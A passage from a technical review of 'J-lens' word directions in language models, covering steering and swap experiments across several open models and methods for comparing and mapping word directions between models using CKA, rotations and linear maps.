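Here d is a word's direction scaled to length one. This edit differs from the coordinate swap in the Claude experiments, which exchanges the amounts of the two vectors. With s = 2 at the best layer, the J-lens version gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs. When the task was to name the company that makes a product, it gave the new product's company for 45%. Swaps along output rows at the same layers succeeded for 2% and 16%, respectively, and random edits of the same size succeeded for at most 1%.

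These swaps change the hidden state by only 1 to 5% of its length, compared with 100% in Murphy and Brostow's test. A random edit that small does almost nothing, so the successful swaps are better evidence that the model uses the direction.

### Replacing Texas with California

The same team tested two-hop questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used only the questions the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about U.S. cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. At the token "Dallas", the J-lens typically had the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens typically did not until layer 22.

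Swapping the Texas direction for California's at that token, with s = 4, made the model answer "Sacramento". Swapping the state gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs at layer 21. For cities elsewhere, swapping the country succeeded in 98% of pairs at layer 18. Swaps that used the output rows instead succeeded in only 38% of pairs for states and 25% for countries. Swapping the city's direction, such as Dallas for Oakland, also worked less often, at 65% for states and 85% for countries.

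These rates are higher than the 54 to 70% in Claude, but the tests are not comparable. Every question here asked for a capital, and the swap was several times stronger than a plain replacement.

The experiment also omits the control that changed the interpretation of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping "Austin" for "Sacramento" at the same token. A linear relation between states and their capitals could therefore explain some of the successes. The results for other countries are more doubtful. In 77% of those questions, the lens showed the capital at the last token no later than the country, which would also happen if the model had memorized the link from city to capital. On the U.S. questions, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases.

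An edit at the right layer can still fail if it is made at the wrong token. To find out which token held the information, Zahedi and colleagues ran the same question about Oakland and copied a whole hidden state from that run into the Dallas run. Copying the state at the city token changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the state at the last token had no effect up to layer 24 and changed the answer from layer 25. By layer 25, attention had moved the information the model needed to the last token.

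"Texas" also ranked first in the J-lens readout at the last token around then, but swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of U.S. pairs and 22% of the others, so a clear readout does not guarantee a successful swap. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". This is some evidence against a strong linear relation, since a California vector that also promoted Sacramento might have produced the capital.

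Editing all positions over many layers avoids having to find the right token. But Neuronpedia's team found that swaps in smaller models easily became too strong, and they had to select fewer layers to get the intended result.

### Words that the lens ranks poorly

Zahedi and colleagues also tried the single-token swap on antonyms and English-to-French translation. Neither kind of direction worked for more than 7% of pairs. But copying the whole hidden state from a prompt with the new word worked for 80% of antonyms and 88% of translations. So the token's hidden state contained what the model needed, but the two words' vectors did not capture it.

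The readouts suggest why. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second among all words from layer 1 onward. At layer 4, it ranked the antonym and translation words about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, with a correlation of 0.45 for antonym words and 0.71 for translation words. One dictionary lists 24 senses of "flat", for example, while "Japan" means much the same thing everywhere. The pattern fits the theory of Ostrow and colleagues, which predicts that averaging keeps a direction only if it has similar effects in different texts.

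By the time the model has determined a word's sense from the surrounding text, it may be too late for an edit. In the example prompts, the J-lens first put "comfortable" among its top five words at layer 23, after the model had already moved the information it needed from that word to later tokens. The swap succeeded for only one of 100 antonym pairs. With s = 4, replacing "undue" with "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20.

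Swaps of word meanings did work in Sonnet 4.5 and on the multilingual prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B. Those edits covered more than one token, and the models are larger, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

### Swaps that change too much

*JLence*, a GitHub repository, contains a replication that follows a blog post about the method and ran on a single Mac. It covers Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion). The main steering test swapped the vectors for France and China in the middle layers while the model answered questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency.

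One swap changed all four answers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 45% before the swap and "Beijing" 42% after it. The answer "French", at 63%, became "Mandarin", at 64%, and "Asia" reached 96%. Swapping countries in Claude gave similar results.

The replication then applied the France-to-China swap to a question about Germany's capital. If the edit affected only France, the answer would stay "Berlin". It did in Qwen 2.5 7B, where "Beijing" stayed at about 0.5%. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, "Berlin" fell from 48% to 0.8%. In Gemma 2 9B, where "Berlin" had 58% before the swap, the swap raised "Beijing" to 72%.

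One possible reason is that the vectors for European countries overlap. A state about Germany would then contain some of the France vector, so the swap would move it toward China too. In these two models, the edit therefore works more like "replace a European country with China". The control holds in one Qwen model but fails in a smaller Qwen and a larger Gemma, so model size alone does not explain the failures.

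*JLence* also reports that the selective effects seen in Claude did not reproduce in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. In these models, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the stated language of a passage, as in Sonnet 4.5, but it also turned the continuation into French. The edit in Sonnet 4.5 covered only the question. Editing the passage or the new text would probably have broader effects, so the choice of positions could matter as much as the model.

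In Gemma 2 9B, removing the 40 strongest J-lens directions from layers 15 to 32 lowered scores on multi-step reasoning by 36%, while removing 40 random directions lowered them by 32%. On more automatic tasks, the J-lens edit lowered scores by 17% and the random edit by 43%. *JLence* concludes that the J-lens edit is not selective, because it hurts reasoning about as much as the random one.

The figures are hard to interpret as evidence for or against replication. The J-lens edit hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic tasks, which matches the direction of the Claude result. But removing a random 1% or so of the hidden states' 3,584 dimensions lowered a model's score by a third or more, which is surprising and suggests a noisy test.

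The lens may also be poor, because the suggested settings for this model average the Jacobian over only about 128 tokens of text to fit the computation into memory, compared with about 128,000 in the Claude work. The edit also removes the same directions at every position, whereas the edit in Claude depended on the position. The repository describes a test on Qwen 2.5 with directions chosen for each input, which also found no selective effect.

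### Steering what a model reports in an image

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, tested word directions in language models not trained on images. The largest was GLM-5.2, with 743 billion parameters. They trained a small network, called an adapter, to turn an image encoder's output into vectors that a frozen language model can take in place of word embeddings. They computed J-lens vectors from 23 images passed through the adapter.

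For a photo of a dog, they added the vector for "cat" at the image tokens covering the dog. The added vector was a fifth as long as the typical hidden state at those positions. They steered 12 images at two layers each, for a total of 24 cases. The score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of them, and the model's written answers changed to "cat".

A random vector, the output row for "cat" and the difference between average states for the two animals each succeeded in at most one case. Adding the J-lens vector at the tokens of the question never worked. The model still gave the dog's color correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the push did not simply erase the information from the image. These controls make the test more informative than a push at every position, because the effect had to pass from the image to the answer.

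Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each with its own adapter. At most one of 12 cases changed at any steering strength, although the models had identified the animals correctly without steering. Computing the vectors separately for each image did not help.

The paper describes this as a case where directions can be readable without being steerable. But the J-lens readings were also weak in these models, which makes the failed steering less puzzling. The J-lens did poorly at telling dogs from cats in the image tokens of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, and it got worse with depth. In the smallest model, it could separate them only in the last layers.

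Qwen 3 models can respond to word directions, since Murphy and Brostow successfully steered the base version of Qwen3-8B on text. The failure may come from how the smaller models process the adapter's vectors, or from a lens that fits them poorly. Lee and colleagues warn against attributing it to size, because the Qwen models also differ from GLM-5.2 in family and in how the team trained their adapters with reinforcement learning.

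GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few of many feed-forward networks, the experts, for each token. A Jacobian describes small changes, and a large push could also change which experts the router chooses. The result on GLM-5.2 shows that this need not prevent steering, at least at a fifth of the typical length. The main obstacle was that Lee and colleagues had to add gradient formulas to the compressed version of the model that they ran.

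*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is a collection of lenses for eight open models, three of which are mixture-of-experts models. For each model, it provides a standard J-lens and an R-lens, which treats certain factors as constants when computing slopes. For two of the mixture-of-experts models, the R-lens also treats the router's choices as constant and multiplies the slopes through a shared, always-active expert by four. The developers chose these settings because they gave the best readouts. The standard J-lenses for the same models don't use these adjustments, and the collection does not test whether the adjustments improve steering.

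### What a failed replication can mean

The failed GPT-2 replication in the blog post mentioned earlier compared how well the logit lens and the J-lens predicted the model's next token, but did not test steering. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Excluding the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's rankings in early layers by up to 20 times, but it still did worse than the logit lens.

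The post considers several explanations: lenses can score well by listing common tokens, a few entries of GPT-2's hidden states are far larger than the rest, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens also does worse on next tokens in Claude, but on GPT-2 it did worse on tokens further ahead as well, which is harder to dismiss. Neither measure tests whether adding a word's vector changes what the model does.

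The studies suggest ways to tell why steering failed. A model that cannot do a task has no intermediate step to edit, which may be why the couplets and arithmetic failed on Qwen 3.6 27B. Zahedi and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly. An experimenter can detect a wrong layer by trying other layers, as with Qwen3-8B, and a wrong token by trying other tokens.

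A poor lens is hard to recognize because it still gives a vector for every word. Two useful checks are whether the J-lens ranks a word highly at that word's own token and whether refitting the lens on more text changes the result. An unsuitable dataset can produce false successes as well as failures. On easy questions about countries, comparing the intermediate swap with an answer swap can show whether the intermediate swap does anything the answer swap doesn't.

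None of these checks can prove that a model lacks usable word directions. The strongest evidence would be steering that fails across layers and strengths while copying the whole hidden state still works. The antonym and translation swaps in Gemma 3 4B come closest, though Zahedi and colleagues edited one token at one layer each time and used a single lens. Copying the state worked there, so the state contained the information, but the J-lens vectors didn't match it. The failures on image tokens and in the removal experiments have no such control, and both could still be explained without assuming that the model lacks usable word directions.

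| Model | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Swap the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the right direction |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Multilingual and misspelled prompts | Replicated |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Two-hop swap | Weak; swapping the answer worked better |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Couplets and arithmetic | Not replicated |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Lens tests with four passages | Reasonable, with little checking |
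| 18 base models, 410M to 14B | Push toward a word at 53% depth | Word ranked first for 92–100% of words |
| Qwen3-8B | Same push | 52% at 53% depth, 98.7% at 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Push at the last token | Output rows work from layers 6–8, J-lens vectors from 22–30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Swap a country or product at its own token | 73% and 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Two-hop swap at the city token | 92% (U.S.) and 98% (elsewhere) |
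| Gemma 3 4B | Two-hop swap at the last token | At most 8% and 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Antonym and translation swaps | At most 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | France-to-China swap | Changed four answers; Germany's capital unaffected |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 9B | France-to-China swap | Changed four answers and disrupted Germany's capital |
| Gemma 2 9B | Spanish-to-French swap | Also turned the continuation into French |
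| Gemma 2 9B | Remove 40 J-lens directions | Hurt reasoning about as much as a random removal |
| GLM-5.2 with a vision adapter | Push "cat" at a dog's image tokens | "Cat" overtook "dog" in 22–24 of 24 cases |
| Qwen 3 4B, 8B and 14B with adapters | Same push | At most 1 of 12 cases |
| GPT-2 small and medium | Predict the next token, no steering | Logit lens better at all but one layer |

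## Comparing word directions across models

The experiments so far tested word directions inside one network at a time. To test whether "dog" has the same kind of direction in two networks, we need to compare its vectors, but we can't do so directly. The J-lens vector for "dog" has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the two have no dot product. Even when two models have the same width, their coordinates don't correspond. Models can also have different numbers of layers, so layer 20 may be near the end of one and halfway through another. A word that is one token in the first model and two in the second has a J-lens vector only in the first.

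### Rotated and stretched copies of a model

The three-word model shows what stays the same when the coordinates change. Suppose that in this model, A, the J-lens vectors at some layer are (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.6) for "puppy" and (0, −1) for "car". Model B is a copy of A that rotates every hidden state at this layer 90 degrees counterclockwise, and its later layers undo the rotation before using the state. The two models give the same output for every text, but B's vectors are (0, 1) for "dog", (−0.6, 0.8) for "puppy" and (1, 0) for "car".

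For each word, the cosine between model A's vector and model B's is 0. A's vector for "dog" is identical to B's vector for "car", so a search for the closest match would pair "dog" with "car". But the angles between words are the same in both models. "Dog" and "puppy" have a cosine of 0.8, "dog" and "car" 0, and "puppy" and "car" −0.6. This suggests comparing the angles between words rather than the vectors' coordinates.

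A stretched copy of A poses a problem for this idea. Model C triples the second coordinate of A's hidden states, and its later layers divide that coordinate by three before using it, so its outputs are again the same as A's. A J-lens vector measures how much a word's score rises per unit of push, and a unit along C's second axis has a third of the effect it has in A. The second entry of each vector is therefore a third of its value in A, which gives (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.2) for "puppy" and (0, −0.33) for "car".

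These vectors predict the same effects as before, but the angles between them have changed. A push of (1, 2) in A corresponds to a push of (1, 6) in C, and both raise "puppy" by 2. The cosine of "dog" and "puppy", however, is now 0.97 instead of 0.8, and that of "puppy" and "car" is −0.24 instead of −0.6.

The general rule covers both copies. Suppose that a matrix M changes the coordinates of the hidden states at some layer, and that the later layers undo the change. Then

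h becomes Mh, and v becomes M⁻ᵀv

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M with its rows and columns exchanged. The effect of a push stays the same, because (M⁻ᵀv) · (Mδ) = v · δ. The dot product of two words' vectors becomes

v(s)ᵀ (MᵀM)⁻¹ v(t)

If M is a rotation, MᵀM is the identity matrix and angles stay the same, but if M stretches some directions more than others, the angles change. Without some reason to rule out such stretches, comparing angles across two models would partly compare arbitrary choices of coordinates.

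### Why normalization makes the angles meaningful

Model C works only if its later layers can undo the stretch exactly. In a real transformer, the attention and feed-forward parts read the hidden state through a normalization step, which interferes with undoing the stretch. With two coordinates, RMSNorm replaces h with √2 h / |h|. The table compares a later layer's input in A with its input in C after the layer divides the second coordinate by three.

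| State in A | Normalized in A | Normalized in C, then corrected | Length relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0.47) | 0.33 |

The corrected state has the right direction but the wrong length, and the error depends on the state. Adjusting the later layer's weights could fix a constant error, but no single matrix fixes all three rows.

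Murphy and Brostow prove that the later layers can absorb a change of coordinates only if M is a rotation, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale. (Reflections count as rotations here.) Suppose that a matrix T makes up for the change, so that normalizing Mh always gives T times the normalized h. Writing out the normalization gives

M⁻¹T h = (|h| / |Mh|) h

for every state h. The matrix M⁻¹T therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself, which is possible only if the multiple is the same for all vectors. So |Mh| / |h| is constant, and M cannot stretch one direction more than another.

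LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which allows one extra kind of change, along the direction in which all entries are equal. J-lens vectors have no component along that direction, so this change doesn't affect the angles between them.

Each model's own behavior therefore fixes the angles between its word vectors, so the angles can be fairly compared across models. Because the proof covers one model at a time, it gives no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar angles. We can only find out by measuring them.

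### A protocol for the comparison

The following steps mostly follow Murphy and Brostow, with additions from studies of how steering experiments go wrong.

1. Choose words that are single tokens in every model's vocabulary.
2. Fit every model's lens in the same way, with the same kind and amount of text.
3. Compare layers at the same relative depth, and repeat the comparison at several depths.
4. Scale each added vector to the median length of the hidden states at its layer.
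5. Steer every model on the same prompts.
6. Repeat each test with random vectors of the same length, with the vectors assigned to the wrong words, and with the output rows.
7. Measure the change in the scores of all words, including those that the experimenter did not steer toward.

For the first step, Murphy and Brostow started from the 40,000 most frequent English words. They kept dictionary words of more than three letters that, with a leading space, are a single token in all five tokenizers. From the remaining 13,369 words, they sampled 1,456 across the range of frequencies, about two thirds of them nouns. The sample excludes rare words and words that split into several tokens, so the results don't cover the words for which the J-lens already works worst.

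The second step was to check how much the choice of text matters. Lenses fitted on different halves of the passages had rank correlations of 0.98 to 1.00 across 14 models. Switching from Wikipedia to general web text changed one model's agreement with the others by at most 0.02. Differences between models that are much larger than this are unlikely to come from noise in the lenses.

The differences in length that step 4 corrects for can be large. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered several models by adding vectors to the output of one feed-forward network. The median length of that output, on the inputs they steered, was about 42 in Qwen3-8B, 25 in Qwen3-4B and 1.3 in Gemma 2 9B. An added vector of length 5 would be about 12% of the median length in Qwen3-8B and almost four times the median in Gemma 2 9B.

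Models should be compared on the same prompts because a steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors for 36 kinds of behavior, such as expressing a personality trait, in Llama 2 7B. The size of the effect varied across prompts, and steering was unreliable for many behaviors. If two models are tested on different prompts, a difference in their average success may come from the prompts alone.

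Braun also built vectors for the same behavior from seven styles of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. So even within one model, where the vectors share coordinates, a low cosine between two vectors doesn't mean they have different effects. His vectors were average differences between hidden states in a single model, so this may apply less to J-lens vectors.

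The last step compares side effects between models, because a success rate can hide large differences. Suppose a push toward "dog" raises the score of "dog" by 3 in two models, but also raises "puppy" by 2 in the first and "car" by 2 in the second. The models would score the same on a test that measures only "dog". Murphy and Brostow subtract the same two averages as in their tests within one model, then compute the rank correlation of what remains.

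### Random vectors that work as well as the intended one

The random vectors in step 6 are useful even though random vectors did almost nothing in earlier tests, such as the tool-calling study by Wu and colleagues. Li and Li found that they had a much larger effect on models choosing among four actions: calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, answering directly and declining.

Li and Li looked for a common type of error in each model, such as calling a tool when the right action was to decline. They trained a classifier to recognize the hidden states that came before such errors. When it flagged an input, they added a vector meant to move the model to the right action. They counted the decisions the vector corrected and, in most of the early runs, subtracted the ones it changed from right to wrong.

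On Llama 3.1 8B, as many as 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the intended one, and on Mistral 7B, 17 of 20 did. On Mistral, the intended vector gained 12 decisions, the same vector with its sign reversed gained 19, and the random vectors gained 29 on average. Without these controls, the gain of 12 would have looked like a modest success.

The intended vector outperformed the same controls in five other models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it gained 79 decisions, while ten random vectors gained 25 on average and at most 50. On Qwen3-8B, none of 59 random vectors came close to matching it.

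A random vector probably does well here because the classifier selects inputs on which the model is likely to be wrong. Almost any push that changes the model's decision therefore has a fair chance of improving it, especially with only four actions to choose from. Random vectors are easier to beat in Murphy and Brostow's steering tests because they are much less likely to put one particular word ahead of 1,499 others by luck. A test that scores only a handful of possible answers, such as a question about which continent a country is in, is closer to Li and Li's setup.

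The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of random vectors. Li and Li estimate the probability of a result arising by chance as (1 + k) / (1 + K), where k of K random vectors match the intended one. If none of 59 match, the estimate is 1/60, or about 0.017. Applying the same rule to Llama, where 5 of 20 matched, gives 6/21, or 0.29. Testing only one random vector gives 1/2 even if it doesn't match, which is very weak evidence.

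These vectors steered decisions about tools and did not correspond to words. Li and Li did not record the layer and strength used in the Llama run, so it is unclear whether that model lacks a usable direction or the settings were poor. The Llama result is best read as a warning about method, and it doesn't contradict the success of J-lens vectors in other Llama models.

Their results also show why step 7 matters. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the intended vector changed the model's action on 153 of 200 flagged errors, 107 to the right action and 46 to a different wrong one. It also spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions that the classifier had flagged by mistake. The net gain of 55 decisions doesn't show how many were corrected and how many were spoiled.

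### Does relative depth match the right layers?

Comparing layers at the same relative depth assumes that both networks do the same processing at that depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, using seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

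For each of the 42 ordered pairs of models, they trained a small network to predict the second model's hidden states at the last token of a prompt from the first model's hidden states for the same prompt. To predict each layer of the second model, the network takes a weighted mix of the first model's layers and converts it to the second model's coordinates. The weights show which of the first model's layers were useful for predicting each layer of the second.

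Most of the weight lay near the line of equal relative depth, so the usual assumption that layers at the same relative depth correspond is a reasonable first guess. But each layer drew on a band of neighboring layers in the other model. When the two models had different numbers of layers, the band curved away from the line in the middle of the network. The weights also changed with the prompt, and versions with fixed weights made worse predictions.

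To measure how much worse predictions get when layers are paired by equal relative depth, Sudakov and colleagues trained the same network with that pairing fixed in advance. They then checked how often a predicted state was closer to the true state for its prompt than to the state for any other test prompt.

| Direction of prediction | Equal relative depth | Learned mix of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Models of similar size | 73% | 83% |
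| Larger to smaller | 76% | 85% |
| Smaller to larger | 69% | 81% |

Matching layers at equal relative depth was the second-best method overall, and it lost the most when the two models came from different families. Pairs that included the Gemma model had the worst predictions and the least clear layer matches.

A mix of several layers contains more information than any single layer, so it could predict better even if each layer had an exact counterpart. The curved band and the dependence on the prompt are harder to explain this way. The study compared hidden states at one position, so the best match for word directions could differ.

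This is one more reason to try several layers in each model when steering, as Murphy and Brostow did with Qwen3-8B. Small mismatches in depth matter less when comparing angles if the models' agreement changes slowly with depth. In Murphy and Brostow's data, agreement is nearly constant between 60% and 87% depth.

### The cosine kernel and CKA

To compare the arrangement of words in two models, Murphy and Brostow first subtract the average of all the J-lens vectors from each one. They then compute the cosine between every pair of words:

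K(s, t) = cos(v(s) − v̄, v(t) − v̄)

where v̄ is the average vector. This table is the model's cosine kernel. It has one row and one column per word, whatever the width of the model, so the tables of two models have the same shape.

In model A, the average vector is (0.6, −0.13). Subtracting it from each word's vector gives cosines of 0.55 for "dog" and "puppy", −0.80 for "dog" and "car", and −0.94 for "puppy" and "car". The rotated model B has the same three cosines.

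Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, turns the similarity of two such tables into one number. It first adjusts each table so that every row and column averages to zero. It then multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the tables:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K′, L′⟩ / (|K′| |L′|)

Here K′ and L′ are the adjusted tables, ⟨K′, L′⟩ is the sum of the products, and |K′| is the square root of ⟨K′, K′⟩. Models A and B score 1.

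Suppose model D has the same table as A but with the labels "dog" and "car" exchanged, so that "puppy" lies near "car" and far from "dog". Its CKA with A is still as high as 0.48, partly because every word has a cosine of 1 with itself in both tables. With only three words, these entries make up a third of each table.

Murphy and Brostow therefore use a debiased version, which leaves out each word's similarity with itself and corrects for the number of words. It needs at least four words, and unrelated tables score 0 on average. Over 1,456 words, tables with shuffled labels scored 0.002.

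### How similarly 23 language models arrange words

Murphy and Brostow computed kernels for 23 base language models, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from the same five families as in their steering tests. They compared only models from different families, because models in one family usually share training data and a tokenizer. This left 207 pairs.

| What the kernel contains | Average CKA across families |
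|---|---|
| J-lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors at 87% depth | 0.78 |
| Output rows | 0.64 |
| Average hidden states for each word | 0.76 |
| J-lens vectors with shuffled words | 0.002 |

The output rows are the baseline for the J-lens vectors, which are made from them. If the layers contributed nothing, the kernels of J-lens vectors would score 0.64 at every depth, as the output rows do. They score lower at the first layer and higher in the late layers. So the directions that favor a word match better across models in the late layers than at the first layer or in the output rows.

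To isolate the layers' contribution, the researchers removed from each J-lens kernel the part that the same model's output rows could predict. The remainders still agreed across families, with CKA rising from 0.40 in the early layers to 0.54 in the late ones. Shared output rows therefore explain part of the agreement, and the layers add to it.

The hidden-state row uses the average state at the last token of text snippets that end in the word. Clipping extreme values raises its score from 0.76 to 0.88, but the researchers do not clip the J-lens vectors. On this measure, the directions that promote words are about as similar across models as the states that words produce.

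A second kernel avoids relying on the argument about normalization. The dot product of a J-lens vector with a hidden state is the same in any coordinates, including those of a stretched copy. Murphy and Brostow therefore asked which pairs of words have readings that rise and fall together over real text:

v(s)ᵀ Σ v(t)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Kernels built this way reached a CKA of 0.91 in the late layers. Replacing the J-lens vectors with output rows reduced this to 0.58. The weighting ignores directions that hidden states rarely use, which may be where the models differ most.

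Larger models agreed more, with late-layer CKA rising by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the growth came below about 1 billion parameters, and the score leveled off above that. On this measure, the data up to 32 billion parameters don't show that the largest models share nearly the same arrangement.

The Gemma 3 models scored 0.66 to 0.71, lower than every other family at every size. Image input can't be the whole reason, because only the models with 4 billion or more parameters accept images, and the smaller, text-only one scores low too. Gemma 3 is also the only family whose J-lens vectors have single coordinates with extreme variance. These coordinates are probably not the explanation either, because removing each model's ten strongest directions slightly worsened the match between vectors mapped from one model to another. Sudakov and colleagues found that a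 Gemma 2 model was hard to match by a different method, which suggests that something in Gemma's design or training sets it apart.

Agreement is lower between language models and image classifiers. Murphy and Brostow compared the language models with 19 image classifiers trained without text, using the 161 image categories with single-token names. The average CKA was 0.34, well above the shuffled scores but less than half the average between language models.

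### What a high CKA does not show

CKA summarizes about a million pairs of words in one number, so two models can score high because their broad groupings match, even if the fine detail differs. A stricter measure is how many of a word's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models. With the covariance-weighted kernels, where CKA is 0.91, about two thirds of the neighbors match. The third that differ may matter to an experimenter who wants to know which words will rise along with "dog".

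A high CKA score also doesn't mean that steering has the same side effects in both models. Murphy and Brostow steered 17 models toward 300 words, using each model's own J-lens vectors, and compared the effects on about 2,200 other words between model families. The rank correlations were only 0.44 to 0.51, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 when they steered with each word's average hidden state instead. The two kinds of vector have nearly the same unclipped CKA, 0.78 and 0.76, so CKA did not predict which kind would have more similar effects across models.

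The large size of the pushes may explain part of the disagreement, since the J-lens formula predicted their side effects only imperfectly even within one model.

Cosines also discard the lengths of the vectors, so two models could have identical kernels even if a push of the same relative size raises "dog" strongly in one and weakly in the other.

The CKA score also does not show where the agreement between models comes from. Networks with random layer weights reach 0.57 if they keep their trained output matrices, because the rows of those matrices pass through the layers nearly unchanged. A CKA of 0.6 would therefore be weak evidence that two models have learned similar computations.

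The kernels describe how the later layers respond to a push, averaged over many texts. They don't show that either model uses its "dog" direction to reason about dogs. Showing that requires edits like the two-hop swaps. Because CKA ignores rotations, even with a score of 1 we wouldn't know which direction corresponds to "dog" in the second model. Finding it requires a map between the two spaces.

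## Moving a word direction from one model into another

To convert the direction for a word such as "dog" from one model (the donor) to another (the receiver), researchers fit a map on words whose vectors they know in both models. They then take a word left out of the fit, map its donor vector, and add the result to the receiver's hidden states. If the receiver now favors that word, the map works for more than the words it was fitted on.

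### A rotation and an unrestricted linear map

Murphy and Brostow compare two kinds of map. Let x(t) be word t's J-lens vector in the donor and y(t) its vector in the receiver, each with the average over the fitting words subtracted. The first map is a rotation, which comes from a singular value decomposition:

M = Σ y(t) x(t)ᵀ = P S Qᵀ

R = P Qᵀ

The decomposition splits the matrix M into a rotation (Qᵀ), a stretch along perpendicular axes (S) and another rotation (P). Dropping S leaves R = PQᵀ, the rotation that best aligns the donor's vectors with the receiver's. If the donor is the wider model, R discards the part of each vector that has no counterpart in the receiver.

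The second map is an unrestricted matrix W, chosen to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ |W x(t) − y(t)|² + λ|W|²

This method is called ridge regression. The penalty λ keeps the entries of W small, and Murphy and Brostow choose λ by checking predictions on words held out from the fit. As λ grows, W approaches M/λ, a scaled copy of the matrix used to compute the rotation. M/λ keeps the stretches that the rotation drops.

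The rotation assumes that the angles between words' vectors, and the vectors' relative lengths, are the same in both models. The linear map assumes only that if the donor's vector for "puppy" is a certain mixture of other words' vectors, the receiver's is the same mixture of its own vectors for those words. This allows one model to be a stretched or skewed version of the other. But between two models of width 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries to estimate, twice as many as a rotation has free parameters, so it can also fit more noise.

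The three-word model A and its copies show the difference. Suppose we fit each map on "puppy" and "car" and hold out "dog", skipping the subtraction of averages because we fit on only two words. For the rotated copy B, the fitted rotation is exactly 90 degrees and sends A's vector for "dog", (1, 0), to B's vector for "dog", (0, 1).

For the stretched copy C, the linear map with a tiny penalty recovers the stretch and sends "dog" to C's own vector, (1, 0). The best rotation, 16 degrees clockwise, sends it to (0.96, −0.28). Pushing C along that vector raises "dog" by 0.96 and "puppy" by 0.71, close to the 1 and 0.8 that C's own vector gives. It also raises "car" by 0.09, which C's own vector doesn't change. So a rotation can carry a word direction between models that differ by a threefold stretch, with the error mainly in the effects on other words. Because of normalization, C can't be a rewritten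 copy of A, but two separately trained models could still differ in this way.

### Results for 56 pairs of models

Murphy and Brostow sorted 17 language models into four groups, of about 1, 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and paired models from different families. This gave 56 pairs, counting each direction separately. For each pair, they fitted the maps on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no stem with those words, so that fitting on "dogs" could not help with "dog". They added each mapped vector to the receiving model's hidden states and compared the scores of 2,500 candidate words.

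Almost any sensible map passes the simplest test, which is whether the steered word ranks first. At 87% depth, the rotated vectors ranked their word first in 96.9 to 99.5% of cases, depending on the size group, and the receiver's own vectors did so in 95.2%. The rotated vectors typically multiplied the word's probability by more than 40 million, about as much as the linear map did. At 53% depth, the rates were 95.5% for the rotation, 91.7% for the linear map and 98.2% for the receiver's own vectors. Because the pushes are so large, this test can barely distinguish a good map from a mediocre one.

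The side effects are more informative. For each held-out word, the researchers measured how the mapped vector and the receiver's own vector each changed the scores of the other 2,499 candidates, then compared the two sets of changes by rank correlation, as in their earlier tests.

| What the map carries | 53% depth | 87% depth |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vector, rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| J-lens vector, rotation after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
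| J-lens vector, linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Output row, linear map | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| J-lens vector, map fitted on shuffled words | at most 0 | at most 0 |

These correlations are higher than the 0.44 to 0.51 found when comparing side effects between models that are each steered with their own J-lens vectors. Here, both steering vectors act through the receiver's layers, so the receiver's peculiarities affect both results and cancel out of the comparison.

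Murphy and Brostow say the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map. That figure is a ratio of two correlations (0.78/0.85 or 0.72/0.78), so it doesn't mean that the rotated vector has 92% of the effect of the receiver's own vector.

The second row of the table explains most of the linear map's lead. Before fitting the rotation, the researchers rescaled each model's vectors so that they varied about equally in every direction, and afterwards they restored the receiver's own spread:

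W = C(B)^½ R C(A)^−½

where C(A) and C(B) are the covariance matrices of the donor's and receiver's vectors, smoothed toward equal variance. The rescaling uses each model's own statistics, so the only thing that ties the two models together is still a rotation. It nearly closes the gap, which suggests that the models spread their word vectors unevenly along different axes but don't otherwise skew them relative to each other.

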